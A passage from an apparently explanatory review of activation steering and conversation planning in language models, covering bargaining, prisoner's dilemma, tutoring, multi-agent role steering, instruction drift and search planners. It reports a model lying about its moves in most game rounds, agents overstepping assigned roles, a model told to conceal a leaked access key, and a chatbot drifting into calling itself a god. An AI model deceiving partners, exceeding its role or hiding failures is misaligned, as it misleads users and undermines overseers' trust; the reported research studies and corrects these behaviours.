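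None of the comparisons between longer conversations was significant. Steering only the first reply scored high on naturalness. The researchers suggest this may be because it sets a tone that the model then keeps without further steering, but the score might equally be due to chance. Two replies are also too few to show whether the effect would last for 20 turns.

### Politer buyers, hardly any more deals

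The bargaining tests used 5,155 CraigslistBargain dialogues for single replies and 515 for longer exchanges. Each simulation continued a human negotiation after the seller had made a concession, with Mistral as the seller and Llama as the buyer. The table combines the style and outcome measures from the paper's appendix. The first three columns of figures show how often the buyer thanked the seller, apologised, or made a direct demand such as "I want it for 50". Price gain is the percentage by which the buyer beat the price in the original human dialogue.

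| Condition | Thanks | Apologies | Direct demands | Agreement | Price gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, unsteered | 15% | 8% | 48% | 3.50% | −0.31% |
| One reply, steered | 44% | 31% | 19% | 4.20% | 0.52% |
| One reply, instructed | 38% | 18% | 30% | 4.08% | 0.40% |
| Two replies, off both times | 18% | 10% | 47% | 4.80% | 0.25% |
| Two replies, off then on | 44% | 28% | 26% | 4.80% | 0.38% |
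| Two replies, on then off | 39% | 19% | 35% | not reported | not reported |
| Two replies, on both times | 51% | 36% | 21% | 6.64% | 0.71% |
| Two replies, instructed | 38% | 20% | 30% | 4.08% | 0.40% |

Steering clearly changed how the buyer spoke, making thanks almost three times as common and direct demands less than half as common. Steering only the second reply produced most of this effect, and steering the first reply as well made no significant difference. When the researchers steered only the first reply, the buyer still thanked the seller more often than an unsteered buyer did. The politeness may have carried over into the second reply, but if the percentages pool both replies, the steered first reply could account for the whole increase.

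The outcomes barely changed, and no comparison showed a significant difference in agreement. Prices improved significantly only in single replies, where steering, the instruction and global steering all did better than the unsteered model. STAR's advantage over the unsteered buyer was 0.83 percentage points, or $1.66 on a $200 bicycle, and STAR did not do significantly better than the instruction.

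These results seem to be based on fewer conversations than the totals suggest. For single replies, the paper reports a p-value of 0.668 for the difference between 3.50% and 4.20%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. With 5,155 conversations in each group, it would be about 0.07, and a value of 0.668 implies fewer than 300 per group. In the longer exchanges, the percentages and p-value fit 13 agreements in 271 conversations without steering and 18 in 271 with it. Five extra agreements are too few to show that steering helped. The instructed model's agreement and price figures are identical in the two settings, which suggests that both comparisons used the same runs.

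Agreement rates of 4% to 7% are hard to reconcile with the 0.41 to 0.78 recorded when the researchers were choosing the strength. The software detects a deal by searching for keywords in the seller's last message, which may partly explain the low rates. It can miss a deal expressed in unexpected words, and it could count "I can't agree to that" as a success.

Asking questions is the behaviour most relevant to planning, and the instruction affected it much more than the vector did. The instructed buyer, whose prompt recommended asking questions, asked one in 45% of its turns. The buyer steered in both replies asked one in 26%, not significantly more than the 20% without steering. The extra questions did not lead to more deals, but in these short exchanges the buyer had at most one more message in which to use an answer.

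### Agreeable players in the prisoner's dilemma

In a game with fixed payoffs, success can be measured without relying on keywords. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo as it played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years.

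The researchers made a vector for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For agreeableness, they ran the model on the same unfinished texts after telling it that its personality was either 100% or 0% agreeable. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences in hidden states varied most. They added this vector in 16 layers at every token the model generated, including those in its written reasoning.

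Without steering, the model lied in 70% of rounds in the median game, announcing one move and making the other. Steering towards agreeableness reduced this to 0% against an opponent programmed to be altruistic and 10% against a selfish one. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered ones. For comparison, going from constant defection to constant cooperation would cut the total by 67%.

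An agreeable player did badly for itself, however. Against an opponent that always defected, the unsteered model typically never cooperated, while the agreeable one cooperated in 44% of rounds. At that rate it would serve, on average,

0.44 × 5 + 0.56 × 3 = 3.88 years per round,

compared with 3 years for a player that always defects. Against opponents that moved at random, steering also lowered the model's median rate of retaliation after a defection from 100% to 25%. In matches between two steered models, agreeable and conscientious players had the best combined results and the worst individual ones.

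This study measured success, whereas some others measure only tone, and it shows that whether a trait helps depends on the partner. A player would do better to cooperate with partners who cooperate and retaliate against those who don't, but the agreeableness vector pushed the model towards cooperating with both. Ong and colleagues tested only one model in the steered games and one set of payoffs, and each message was a single word, "cooperate" or "defect", so the result may not carry over in detail to open conversation.

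### One direction for 21 tutors

Tutoring is closer to ordinary dialogue, and a good tutor must think ahead to what a student will be able to do next. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce the styles of 21 human tutors from their online maths lessons.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate all the tutors together, so that it would write like an average tutor. For each point in a lesson, they then had two messages: what the real tutor wrote and what the average-tutor model would write. They learned a vector *v* that made the real message more likely and the model's message less likely. Every tutor shared the same vector, but each had a personal multiplier δ, and these multipliers averaged 1. The researchers could also adjust the overall strength α:

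*h*′ = *h* + αδ*v*

In the middle of lessons, steering raised the similarity in meaning between the model's messages and the real tutor's from 0.385 to 0.426, where 1 would be a near-perfect match. A model judge preferred the steered message's style 58.7% of the time. At the start of lessons, similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321, probably because tutors greet students similarly and the vector exaggerated the style. Lee and colleagues suggest steering less strongly for such routine messages.

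The tutors' multipliers differed little. Their spread implies that a tutor one standard deviation above the average received only about 11% more of the vector. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a difference between all the human tutors and the average-tutor model, rather than from the tutors' individual styles. Swapping the multipliers between tutors would test this. If the scores stayed the same, giving each tutor their own multiplier would be contributing little.

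The study measured only how closely the steered model resembled a tutor. It had no human raters and did not examine whether students learned more. In one example, a student who needed to divide 13 by 2 proposed dividing 12 by 2, and the steered model replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up. Short, approving messages may resemble those of a busy tutor, but this one reinforced a mistake.

Lee and colleagues added the vector at the last layer, which helps explain such errors. An edit there multiplies the relative odds of two tokens by nearly the same factor in every context. If the vector doubles the odds of "Yes" over "No", it does so whether the student is right or wrong. The steered model may still correctly answer "No" if the unsteered model favoured it strongly enough, but the vector adds no information about which answer is right.

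### Why a constant direction sets a manner

The earlier example of a buyer with two messages left shows what it costs to use the same setting in every turn. Asking first was worth 6.3 points and offering immediately 4.54. Suppose that a fixed setting makes the buyer ask with the same probability *q* in each turn. Its average result is

V(*q*) = 4.54 + 1.22*q* − 5.76*q*²

The buyer does best when it asks questions about 11% of the time, but this adds only 4.60 points. If it asks more often, too many of its final messages are questions whose answers it can no longer use. Almost all the benefit of asking questions first depends on the buyer not asking more afterwards.

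A real language model behaves differently from turn to turn, so a constant vector can do better than this. Suppose that the unsteered model asks 30% of the time in its first message, but only 5% of the time once it has an answer. A vector that multiplies the odds of asking by five would raise these figures to 68% and 21%. The buyer now usually asks first and then makes an offer. But the unsteered model was already more likely to ask in its first message than after getting an answer, and the vector also makes the useless second question about four times as common.

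Edits in early layers, such as STAR's, leave more layers after them that can respond to the situation. A vector for politeness may produce thanks after a concession and an apology before a refusal. The vector contains no information about the particular seller or how many turns remain, so any good timing has to come from the model. Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, found a constant direction that governs whether a model keeps asking questions, and they warn that it could be abused.

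### Letting the strength depend on the conversation

Steering more weakly during greetings, as Lee and colleagues suggest, would require recognising the current stage of a lesson. A probe can do this. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used probes to steer teams of language models that build software together. Each model has a role, such as programmer or reviewer, and the teams often go wrong when one model does another's job, for example when a reviewer rewrites code instead of commenting on it.

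For each role, the researchers computed a vector from the average difference between hidden states with and without the role's instructions. They also trained a probe to distinguish models that were keeping to the role from models that were overstepping it. Before each new token, the probe estimates the probability *p* of overstepping, and the software adds the role vector in proportion:

*h*′ = *h* + α*p**v*

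With α = 4, a reviewer that is probably behaving correctly (*p* = 0.05) receives 0.2 times the vector. If it starts to rewrite the code and *p* rises to 0.9, it receives 3.6 times the vector. Earlier methods used similar conditions to correct untruthful answers and to avoid making models refuse harmless requests.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 software tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one model overstepped its role, for two team systems that used different language models.

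| Method | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original role instructions | 42.67% | 25.33% |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.92% | 18.75% |
| Checking each reply and regenerating | 15.25% | 15.33% |
| Retraining on good examples | 11.50% | 19.33% |
| Steering with the probe | 7.75% | 7.83% |

The study also scored the finished software on completeness, consistency and whether it runs. The average of the three was 10.0% to 11.1% higher than with the original instructions. The teams finished at least 1.5 times as fast and used 27% to 39% fewer tokens. The quality score measures task success, but the task doesn't involve persuading a partner with different interests.

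The main comparison doesn't include the role vector at a constant strength, so it doesn't show how much the probe contributed. A control with the same average steering strength, spread evenly over all tokens, would separate the benefit of the vector from the benefit of applying it at the right moments. Yang and colleagues also chose the layer where the probe read the hidden states best, although the dashboard study had found that the probes that read a property best weren't the best for changing a reply.

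In bargaining, a probe could select the kind of offer as well as its strength. In the earlier example of sellers who want either quick collection or cash, an offer succeeds 70% of the time if it meets the seller's concern and 10% if it doesn't. A constant vector for offering quick collection would succeed 40% of the time, no more often than a buyer who guesses. If a probe identifies the seller's concern correctly in 90% of cases and the software adds the matching vector, the success rate rises to

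0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%.

This works only if the seller has already revealed what matters to her. Before that, the system needs a rule that adds a question vector while the probe's output is uncertain and removes it once the answer is clear. The system could then ask first and make the right offer afterwards. As with Dialogue Action Tokens, though, the planning would have happened before the conversation, when a researcher wrote the rule or training produced one.

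## How long steering lasts in a conversation

Most of the fixed vectors described so far acted on only one or two replies. A negotiation can last 20 turns, and steering gets harder as the conversation goes on. The model's input comes to include its own steered messages and the partner's responses to them. The software usually also keeps results from earlier turns, so old edits continue to affect new replies. A direction that made the model more agreeable in the first turn may have a different effect by the tenth.

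### How old edits stay in memory

When a language model processes a token, each attention head computes a key *k* and a value *v* from the token's hidden state. To write a later token, the head computes a query *q*, compares it with the key of every token so far, and takes a weighted average of the values:

output = Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) *v*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key. A token's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. Neither changes as the conversation grows, so the software stores both in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

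If a researcher adds a vector at layer 15 while a model writes its first message, the layers above compute their keys and values from the edited states, and these stay in the cache. If the researcher keeps adding the vector during the second message, it affects each new token directly and also through attention to the cached keys and values. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that small edits can compound in this way through later layers and tokens, until the model is "oversteered" and its writing gets worse.

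If each reply receives a steering push of 1, and half of the previous reply's total carries over, the totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If 80% carries over, they approach 5, so a strength that suited the first reply could be far too high by the tenth. To keep the total at 1 when half carries over, the researcher would have to add 1 in the first reply and only 0.5 in each later one.

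Belitsky and colleagues avoid the build-up by editing the cache once, before the model starts to write. They add vectors to the stored key and value of a single prompt token in every layer. The model doesn't process those entries again, so the edit can't grow from layer to layer. They used this method to make small models reason step by step, with mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on science questions but fell from 76.3% to 75.8% on maths problems.

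Brief steering can work too. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied existing steering vectors to only the last token of the prompt, or to a short span starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of written reasoning. They also proved that, if an attention head's weights meet a certain condition, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect on a single attention calculation as adding a token to the prompt, with everything else held fixed.

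The added vector seems to matter for as long as it remains in the hidden states. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late in the network, at block 18 or beyond, so the model had not quickly turned the edit into another representation that could sustain itself. When the effect of a brief edit does last, it probably lasts because the cache still holds traces of the vector and the first steered words influence the next ones. The same steering might therefore fade sooner on a service that discards its cache between messages and rebuilds it from the text.

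### Instructions that fade

A written instruction stays in the conversation history, but its influence can weaken. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. To test a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a preset question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction.

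Across 200 conversations, the tested model followed its own instruction less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. A model instructed to be a firm buyer might similarly take on the manner of an eager seller.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the instruction. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply between turns. This shows that attention to the instruction and compliance with it decline together, but not that one causes the other. Their remedy, which increases attention to the instruction as the model writes, compared well with two alternatives, including repeating the instruction before every user message.

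Some newer models still drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some, mostly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Compacting the earlier session did not reliably reset the drift. The models continued transcripts that another model had produced, so the benchmark does not show how far each would drift in a session of its own.

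*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in the hidden states of three open models, along the main direction that distinguishes roles. The models moved away from their usual assistant role most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed in it in conversations about programming. The two results on programming may be compatible, since a model can keep working as an assistant while its answers about itself change. The finding about therapy is more worrying for emotional support.

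### Context as evidence against a vector

A vector that keeps the same strength can also lose out to the conversation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain both drift and steering as changes in how strongly a model believes that some behaviour is called for. Each example of the behaviour in the conversation is evidence for it, while a vector changes the belief the model started with. The two effects add up in log-odds:

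log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* + *am* + *cN*ᵏ

Here *p* is the probability of the behaviour, *b* is the model's initial leaning, *m* is the strength of the vector and *a* is its effect per unit. *N* is the number of examples so far, and *c* sets their weight. The exponent *k* is below 1 because later examples count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose a buyer model starts out very unlikely to give in on price (*b* = −6), and earlier concessions make further ones more likely, with *c* = 2 and *k* = 0.5. Without steering, the probability of giving in reaches 50% after 9 concessions. A vector against conceding, with *am* = −4, delays this point to 25 concessions. With the vector, the probability rises sharply from 0.2% after 4 concessions to 12% after 16 and 88% after 36. A test that stopped after 4 concessions would therefore make the vector look like a lasting fix.

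Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 questions with answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning, then measured how likely it was to answer a new yes-or-no question as that persona would. On data not used for fitting, the predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took to reach the turning point, with a correlation of 0.97.

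The fit is impressive, but these conversations were unusually uniform, since every example pointed the same way. In a real negotiation, a model might concede once, refuse twice and then change the subject. The formula also held only for moderate steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models. For long conversations, the formula's most questionable assumption is that *a* stays constant, which means a vector always pushes the model in the same direction by the same amount.

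### Directions that reverse

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a case where that assumption fails. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its hidden state as it processed the answer.

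After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, a simple version of the probe classified false answers as true and true ones as false. The probe may have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers trained a new one on questions with and without the opposite-day opening. This produced a "factuality" direction that such an instruction didn't reverse.

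They then replayed two conversations. In one, a published discussion, a chatbot talks about its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, answers to questions about the conversation's topic had switched sides along the factuality direction, so false answers looked true. Answers about general science stayed roughly where they were. The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe worked reliably, starting about a third of the way through the network, so choosing a different layer wouldn't avoid it.

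The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

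"Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a model that always said yes would have scored 50%. A score of 0% on chakras means that the model systematically gave the wrong answer. The 36.4% on consciousness is less clear-cut, because it would fit 8 correct answers out of 22, and someone guessing at random would do that badly about one time in seven. It is still a large drop from 86.4%. Whether a language model is conscious is also more debatable than the claims about chakras, which is partly why the researchers included the chakra claims.

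Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. When they replayed an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped with each change of speaker. Science fiction that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect, even when it was about a conscious language model. After the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asked the model to review its answers and the model criticised them. The representations then moved partway back.

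This interpretation matters for simulated bargaining, where one model often plays both buyer and seller. A direction estimated while it plays the buyer may not represent the same thing when it plays the seller.

Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal than the 27-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model barely changed. The smallest model may have been worse at following a long conversation, so size itself may not be the cause. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but the researchers couldn't run the main test on it because it scored only 52.2% on the consciousness questions before any conversation.

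In a separate steering experiment, the researchers again used general questions to find a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding this direction before any conversation made the model more inclined to say yes to questions about both topics. It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more inclined to say no.

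This is direct evidence that a vector can work in one turn and backfire in a later one. It does not show that the reversed factuality direction caused the wrong answers, because the steering used a different direction at a different token. Both conversations were extreme, and an ordinary one, such as haggling over a bicycle, might never reverse a direction for politeness. The consciousness result also shows that steering can keep working even in a strange conversation. But the two conversations were broadly similar and had opposite outcomes, so a researcher could hardly have predicted which outcome to expect.

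### Twenty turns at a constant strength

The longest direct comparison of steering methods, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026), ran for 20 turns. The goal was to make Qwen3-8B keep working a given concept, such as islands, textures or mathematics, into its replies. The comparison used five concepts and 30 conversations per method, with replies of up to 300 tokens. The user's messages came from a fixed list of follow-up questions that made sense only in light of the earlier replies.

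The cache kept the edited states from every earlier turn. By the last turn, it could hold up to 5,700 steered tokens that the model had written, and the model was still receiving the vector at full strength.

Their new method tries to remove irrelevant content from a steering vector. An ordinary difference of means between texts about islands and other texts may also contain a difference in length, style or subject. Xenos and colleagues start from the difference between the target concept's average hidden state, μₜ, and the average for all concepts, μ. They then keep only the part that lies in certain directions, those along which examples of the target concept spread out more than examples of other concepts do:

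*v* = *P*(μₜ − μ)

*P* is the matrix that discards everything else. A test of this filter used vectors built from examples that came mostly from a single topic. This cut the vectors' score by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it.

A model judge rated each reply for the concept and for fluency. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | Replies on target | Replies on target and fluent |
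|---|---|---|
| New subspace method | 95% → 98% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 52% → 37% |
| Standard contrastive addition | 51% → 50% | 36% → 10% |

Standard contrastive addition, the difference-of-means method, kept the concept in about half of the replies throughout, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck repeating itself. With the system prompt, the writing stayed fluent but the concept faded. Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts hidden states in several layers, lost some of both the concept and the fluency. Fluency also fell with the new method, from 98% to 83%. Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations of more than 20 turns may need a steering strength that declines over time.

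By the end, the new method had overtaken the system prompt by nine percentage points, but this lead could be due to chance. Each figure rests on about 90 replies, so the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors even if all the replies were independent. Replies from the same conversation resemble each other, so the evidence for the lead is weaker still. The collapse of contrastive addition is far too large to be due to chance.

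But part of that collapse may come from how the researchers chose the steering strengths, since they tuned every method on the first reply only. A weaker setting might have scored lower at the start and much higher at turn 20, as the calculation of accumulating pushes suggests. It is also unclear whether the cache or the repetitive text in the history caused the damage. To test this, the researchers could rebuild the cache before each turn by processing the text without steering. If the loops persisted, the text would be enough to cause them.

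The judge's ratings are another source of doubt. In a separate test with single replies, its concept ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, but its fluency ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, partly because people gave most replies full marks for fluency. Mentioning islands in every reply is also much easier than sustaining a bargaining strategy, which should change as the seller responds.

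### Pushing only as far as needed

If old edits accumulate, one remedy is to measure how far a hidden state already lies in the wanted direction and add only what is missing. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, first released in April, compared two such methods with constant addition. Let *v* be a steering direction of length 1. The position of a hidden state along it is ρ = *h* · *v*, and a classifier supplies a threshold θ that separates honest from dishonest answers, for example. Both methods leave a token alone if ρ is at or above θ. Below it, they apply one of these rules:

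Push to a target *s*: *h*′ = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*v*

Mirror: *h*′ = *h* + 2α(θ − ρ)*v*

With α = 1, the mirror method moves a state as far above the threshold as it was below. The table shows what happens to three tokens if the threshold is 0, the target is 3 and the constant method adds 4.

| Position before | Constant addition | Push to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
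| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Constant addition moves every token by the same amount, so even the token already at 2 moves to 6. The other two methods leave that token unchanged.

The researchers tested all three on Llama-3.3-70B, using the system prompt to instruct it to behave badly. In 20 scenarios of five turns each, the model had to conceal a failure, such as publishing a company's secret access key, while a simulated user asked about one aspect of the failure per turn. In 40 other conversations of ten turns each, it had to be dismissive towards a distressed user. The vectors were meant to restore honesty in the first test and compassion in the second.

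All three methods sustained the wanted trait to the last turn, but they differed in writing quality. Constant addition caused the most repetition in both tests, the mirror method the least, and pushing to a target fell in between. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn nine under constant addition, and coherence declined, while the other two methods preserved coherence. Stability results were similar in both tests on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

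The mirror method may produce cleaner writing partly because it steers more weakly. In single replies, it raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 62 out of 100, while constant addition raised it to 75 and pushing to a target raised it to 77. A fairer comparison would set the methods to reach the same honesty score and then count repetitions.

The "target" is also more extreme than its name suggests. In the multi-turn tests on Llama, it lay 24 or 36 standard deviations beyond the average position of the compassionate or honest answers. The standard deviations are for averages over whole answers, and single tokens vary more, but the target is still well outside the model's ordinary range. The method's effect is limited mainly because it leaves tokens above the threshold unchanged.

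That protection depends on a well-placed threshold. On Llama, ordinary text unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the threshold, so the method steered it too. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped by 16 percentage points with the push-to-target method, compared with 13 for constant addition and about 3 for the mirror method. On Qwen, the push-to-target method lowered accuracy by less than one point. A threshold set by comparing firm with yielding negotiators could likewise cause unneeded steering when the conversation turns to collection times.

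### What a planner has to adjust

A planner that steers every turn has to decide when to apply its vector. Steering while the model reads can matter more than steering while it writes. In the honesty experiment, constant addition at the same layer and strength raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 75 when it covered every token, including the prompt, but only to 38 when it covered just the reply. Most of the benefit apparently came from changing how the model stored its instructions. The effect of steering a negotiator may therefore depend on whether the vector is active while the model processes the seller's message.

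After that, steering only some of the time may be enough. Zhu and Zhu found that it was enough within single responses. STAR tested a similar idea by switching steering on and off across two replies, but had too few ratings to settle the question. A useful next experiment would be to steer only the first few tokens of each reply over 20 turns and compare the result with steering every token.

The right steering strength depends on the effects of earlier turns. Before each reply, a planner could measure the model's position along the steering direction and add only enough to reach the target, which would have kept the earlier example at 1 instead of letting it climb to 2 or 5. It might also need to steer more strongly as evidence for the unwanted behaviour builds up in the conversation. Accumulation is less of a problem for Dialogue Action Tokens when it places its vectors before the conversation,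 because the model then reprocesses the whole history with each new pair of vectors, and only the words of earlier steered messages carry over.

Measuring a position along a direction doesn't help if steering along that direction now has a different effect. Before steering, a planner could add a small amount of the vector and check whether the wanted next words become more or less probable. This takes one extra run of the model and would have detected the reversal after the chakra conversation. Replacing a reversed direction is harder, because the new one must be computed from examples with the same conversation history. The new direction may also be weaker. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors computed after several examples had less effect than vectors of the same length computed from a single question.

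Dialogue Action Tokens chooses a new action from the current hidden state at every turn, so it doesn't depend on a fixed direction. In principle, it could learn to replace a vector that works early in a conversation with a different one later. But its training conversations lasted only three rounds, so it could not learn what its vectors do in later rounds.

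## How search, written reasoning and retraining compare with steering

Dialogue Action Tokens learns about later rounds only in training and never tries out a message before sending it. Other systems simulate during the conversation what each message might lead to, write down their view of the partner before replying, or change the model's weights.

### Search through simulated conversations

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from Go programs, estimates the value of a move by playing out many possible continuations. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) applied it to conversation in a system called GDP-Zero. One language model does all the work: different prompts have it suggest promising kinds of move, write both speakers' messages and estimate how well the conversation is going. Before each turn, the system repeats four steps:

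1. **Selection:** it follows the most promising branch among the moves it has explored so far.
2. **Expansion:** it adds a new move to the end of that branch.
3. **Evaluation:** the model estimates how likely the conversation is to succeed from there.
4. **Backpropagation:** the estimate updates the average score of every move on the branch.

A branch is a sequence of types of move, such as "ask a question, then make an offer", rather than a fixed script. GDP-Zero stores several versions of the messages at each point, so one branch can cover both a seller who answers helpfully and one who doesn't.

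In the selection step, the search has to balance moves that have scored well against moves it has hardly tried. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, give the standard rule, which picks the move with the highest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + λ√( log N(*s*) / N(*s*, *a*) )

*Q* is the move's average score so far, *N*(*s*) counts visits to this point in the conversation, and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried the move there. Suppose asking a question has averaged 6 over four tries and an immediate offer scored 5 on its only try. With λ = 2, asking has a total of 7.27 and offering has 7.54, so the search tries the offer again. If the second try scores 3, the offer's average falls to 4 and its total to 5.89, and the search goes back to asking.

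Unlike any steering method covered so far, this system simulates possible futures of the conversation and compares them before it replies. It is also very slow, because the language model has to write every simulated message. According to Chen and colleagues, who cite GDP-Zero's results, it needed about 740 seconds per turn to plan reasonably well. Current hardware and models would cut that time, but simulating dozens of conversations per reply will always take far more computation than writing the reply directly.

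Search also depends on how accurately it simulates the conversation partner. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search that repeatedly simulates whole conversations, keeps the best sequence of strategies found so far, and makes those strategies more likely in the next simulation. The deeper version of this search succeeded in 98% to 100% of conversations on four tasks, including bargaining and charity appeals. But the algorithm is given a description of the user's personality and decision-making style, which it uses to simulate replies, and the test users were language models playing the parts set out in such descriptions. A buyer contacting a stranger doesn't have a description like this.

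### Search in a space of meanings

Chen and colleagues designed SCOPE to search without writing out simulated messages. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and the search predicts how those numbers will change.

SCOPE first learns from recorded conversations. One small network predicts what kind of reply the assistant might give from a given point, and another predicts where the conversation will be after the user responds. Both produce a range of outcomes, since users may respond in different ways. A third model estimates the reward at each point, and the reward for a turn is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For example, if the estimated length of the user's messages rises from 120 to 165 tokens, the reward for that turn is 45.

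During a conversation, the language model writes a few candidate replies. SCOPE converts each one to a change in the summary, runs the tree search on the summaries without generating more text, and sends the candidate with the highest estimated value. Each simulated continuation takes about 1/92 as long as in ordinary tree search.

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on 100 conversation openings, with a language model playing the user for five turns. One reward was the total length of the user's messages, as a rough measure of engagement, and the other was how harmless the conversation was. With one second of planning per turn, SCOPE scored higher on both rewards than ordinary tree search did with 70 seconds. The reported gain in length was about 150 tokens over five turns. SCOPE also beat a method that picked the reply with the best immediate reward, which is some evidence that taking later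 turns into account helped.

The 70 seconds are less than a tenth of the 740 that GDP-Zero reportedly needed, so the ordinary search may not have had enough time. The result shows that SCOPE is better when time is short, but not that its predictions beat a full simulation. Looking further ahead improved the results up to a depth of four turns. Chen and colleagues conclude that a search needn't go much deeper, but the test conversations lasted only five turns, so there were few turns left to search.

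Neither reward measures whether a conversation leads to a deal or a donation. A user may write more because the conversation is interesting, or because the assistant keeps misunderstanding them. Bargaining would also be a harder test of the summaries, because "$150" and "$165" have similar meanings but very different consequences. SCOPE can only choose among the candidates it gets, so if the best reply is to ask why the bicycle is for sale and no candidate includes that question, SCOPE can't select it.

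### Strategies learned outside the model

A separate planner can learn in advance which kind of move to make, which avoids searching during the conversation. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) presents PPDPP, a system that trains a small planner first on dialogues people have labelled with strategies, then by reinforcement learning with feedback from a language model. The main model receives the chosen strategy as an instruction, and its weights stay fixed. The planner can choose only from a predefined list of strategies, and it learns partly from simulated conversations.

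*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) removed both restrictions. Its system, LDPP, uses recorded dialogues to learn both its strategies and when to use them. Training has three stages.

In the first stage, a network reads each recorded reply and describes it as a mixture of 24 learned vectors. If a reply is 70% vector 3 and 30% vector 8, its strategy is

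*z* = 0.7*Z*₃ + 0.3*Z*₈

A second network, the P-Former, converts *z* into eight artificial tokens. The frozen language model receives these along with the conversation so far and has to reproduce the original reply. The vectors therefore come to represent what the conversation doesn't reveal about the reply, such as whether it comforts, asks or advises. Replies that rely on the same vector do have similar meanings.

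The first network can't be used in a live conversation, because it takes the reply as input. In the second stage, a planner learns to predict the strategy from the conversation alone. Its training uses only replies that received a high enough reward. ChatGPT supplies the rewards by rating the state of the conversation after every turn, from −1 if the user feels worse to 1 if the problem is solved.

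The third stage is offline reinforcement learning. As in Dialogue Action Tokens, one network estimates Q, here the value of using a strategy at a given point, with later turns included. Another estimates V, the value of that point in general. The planner then imitates the recorded strategies again, with each example weighted by

exp( τ(Q − V) )

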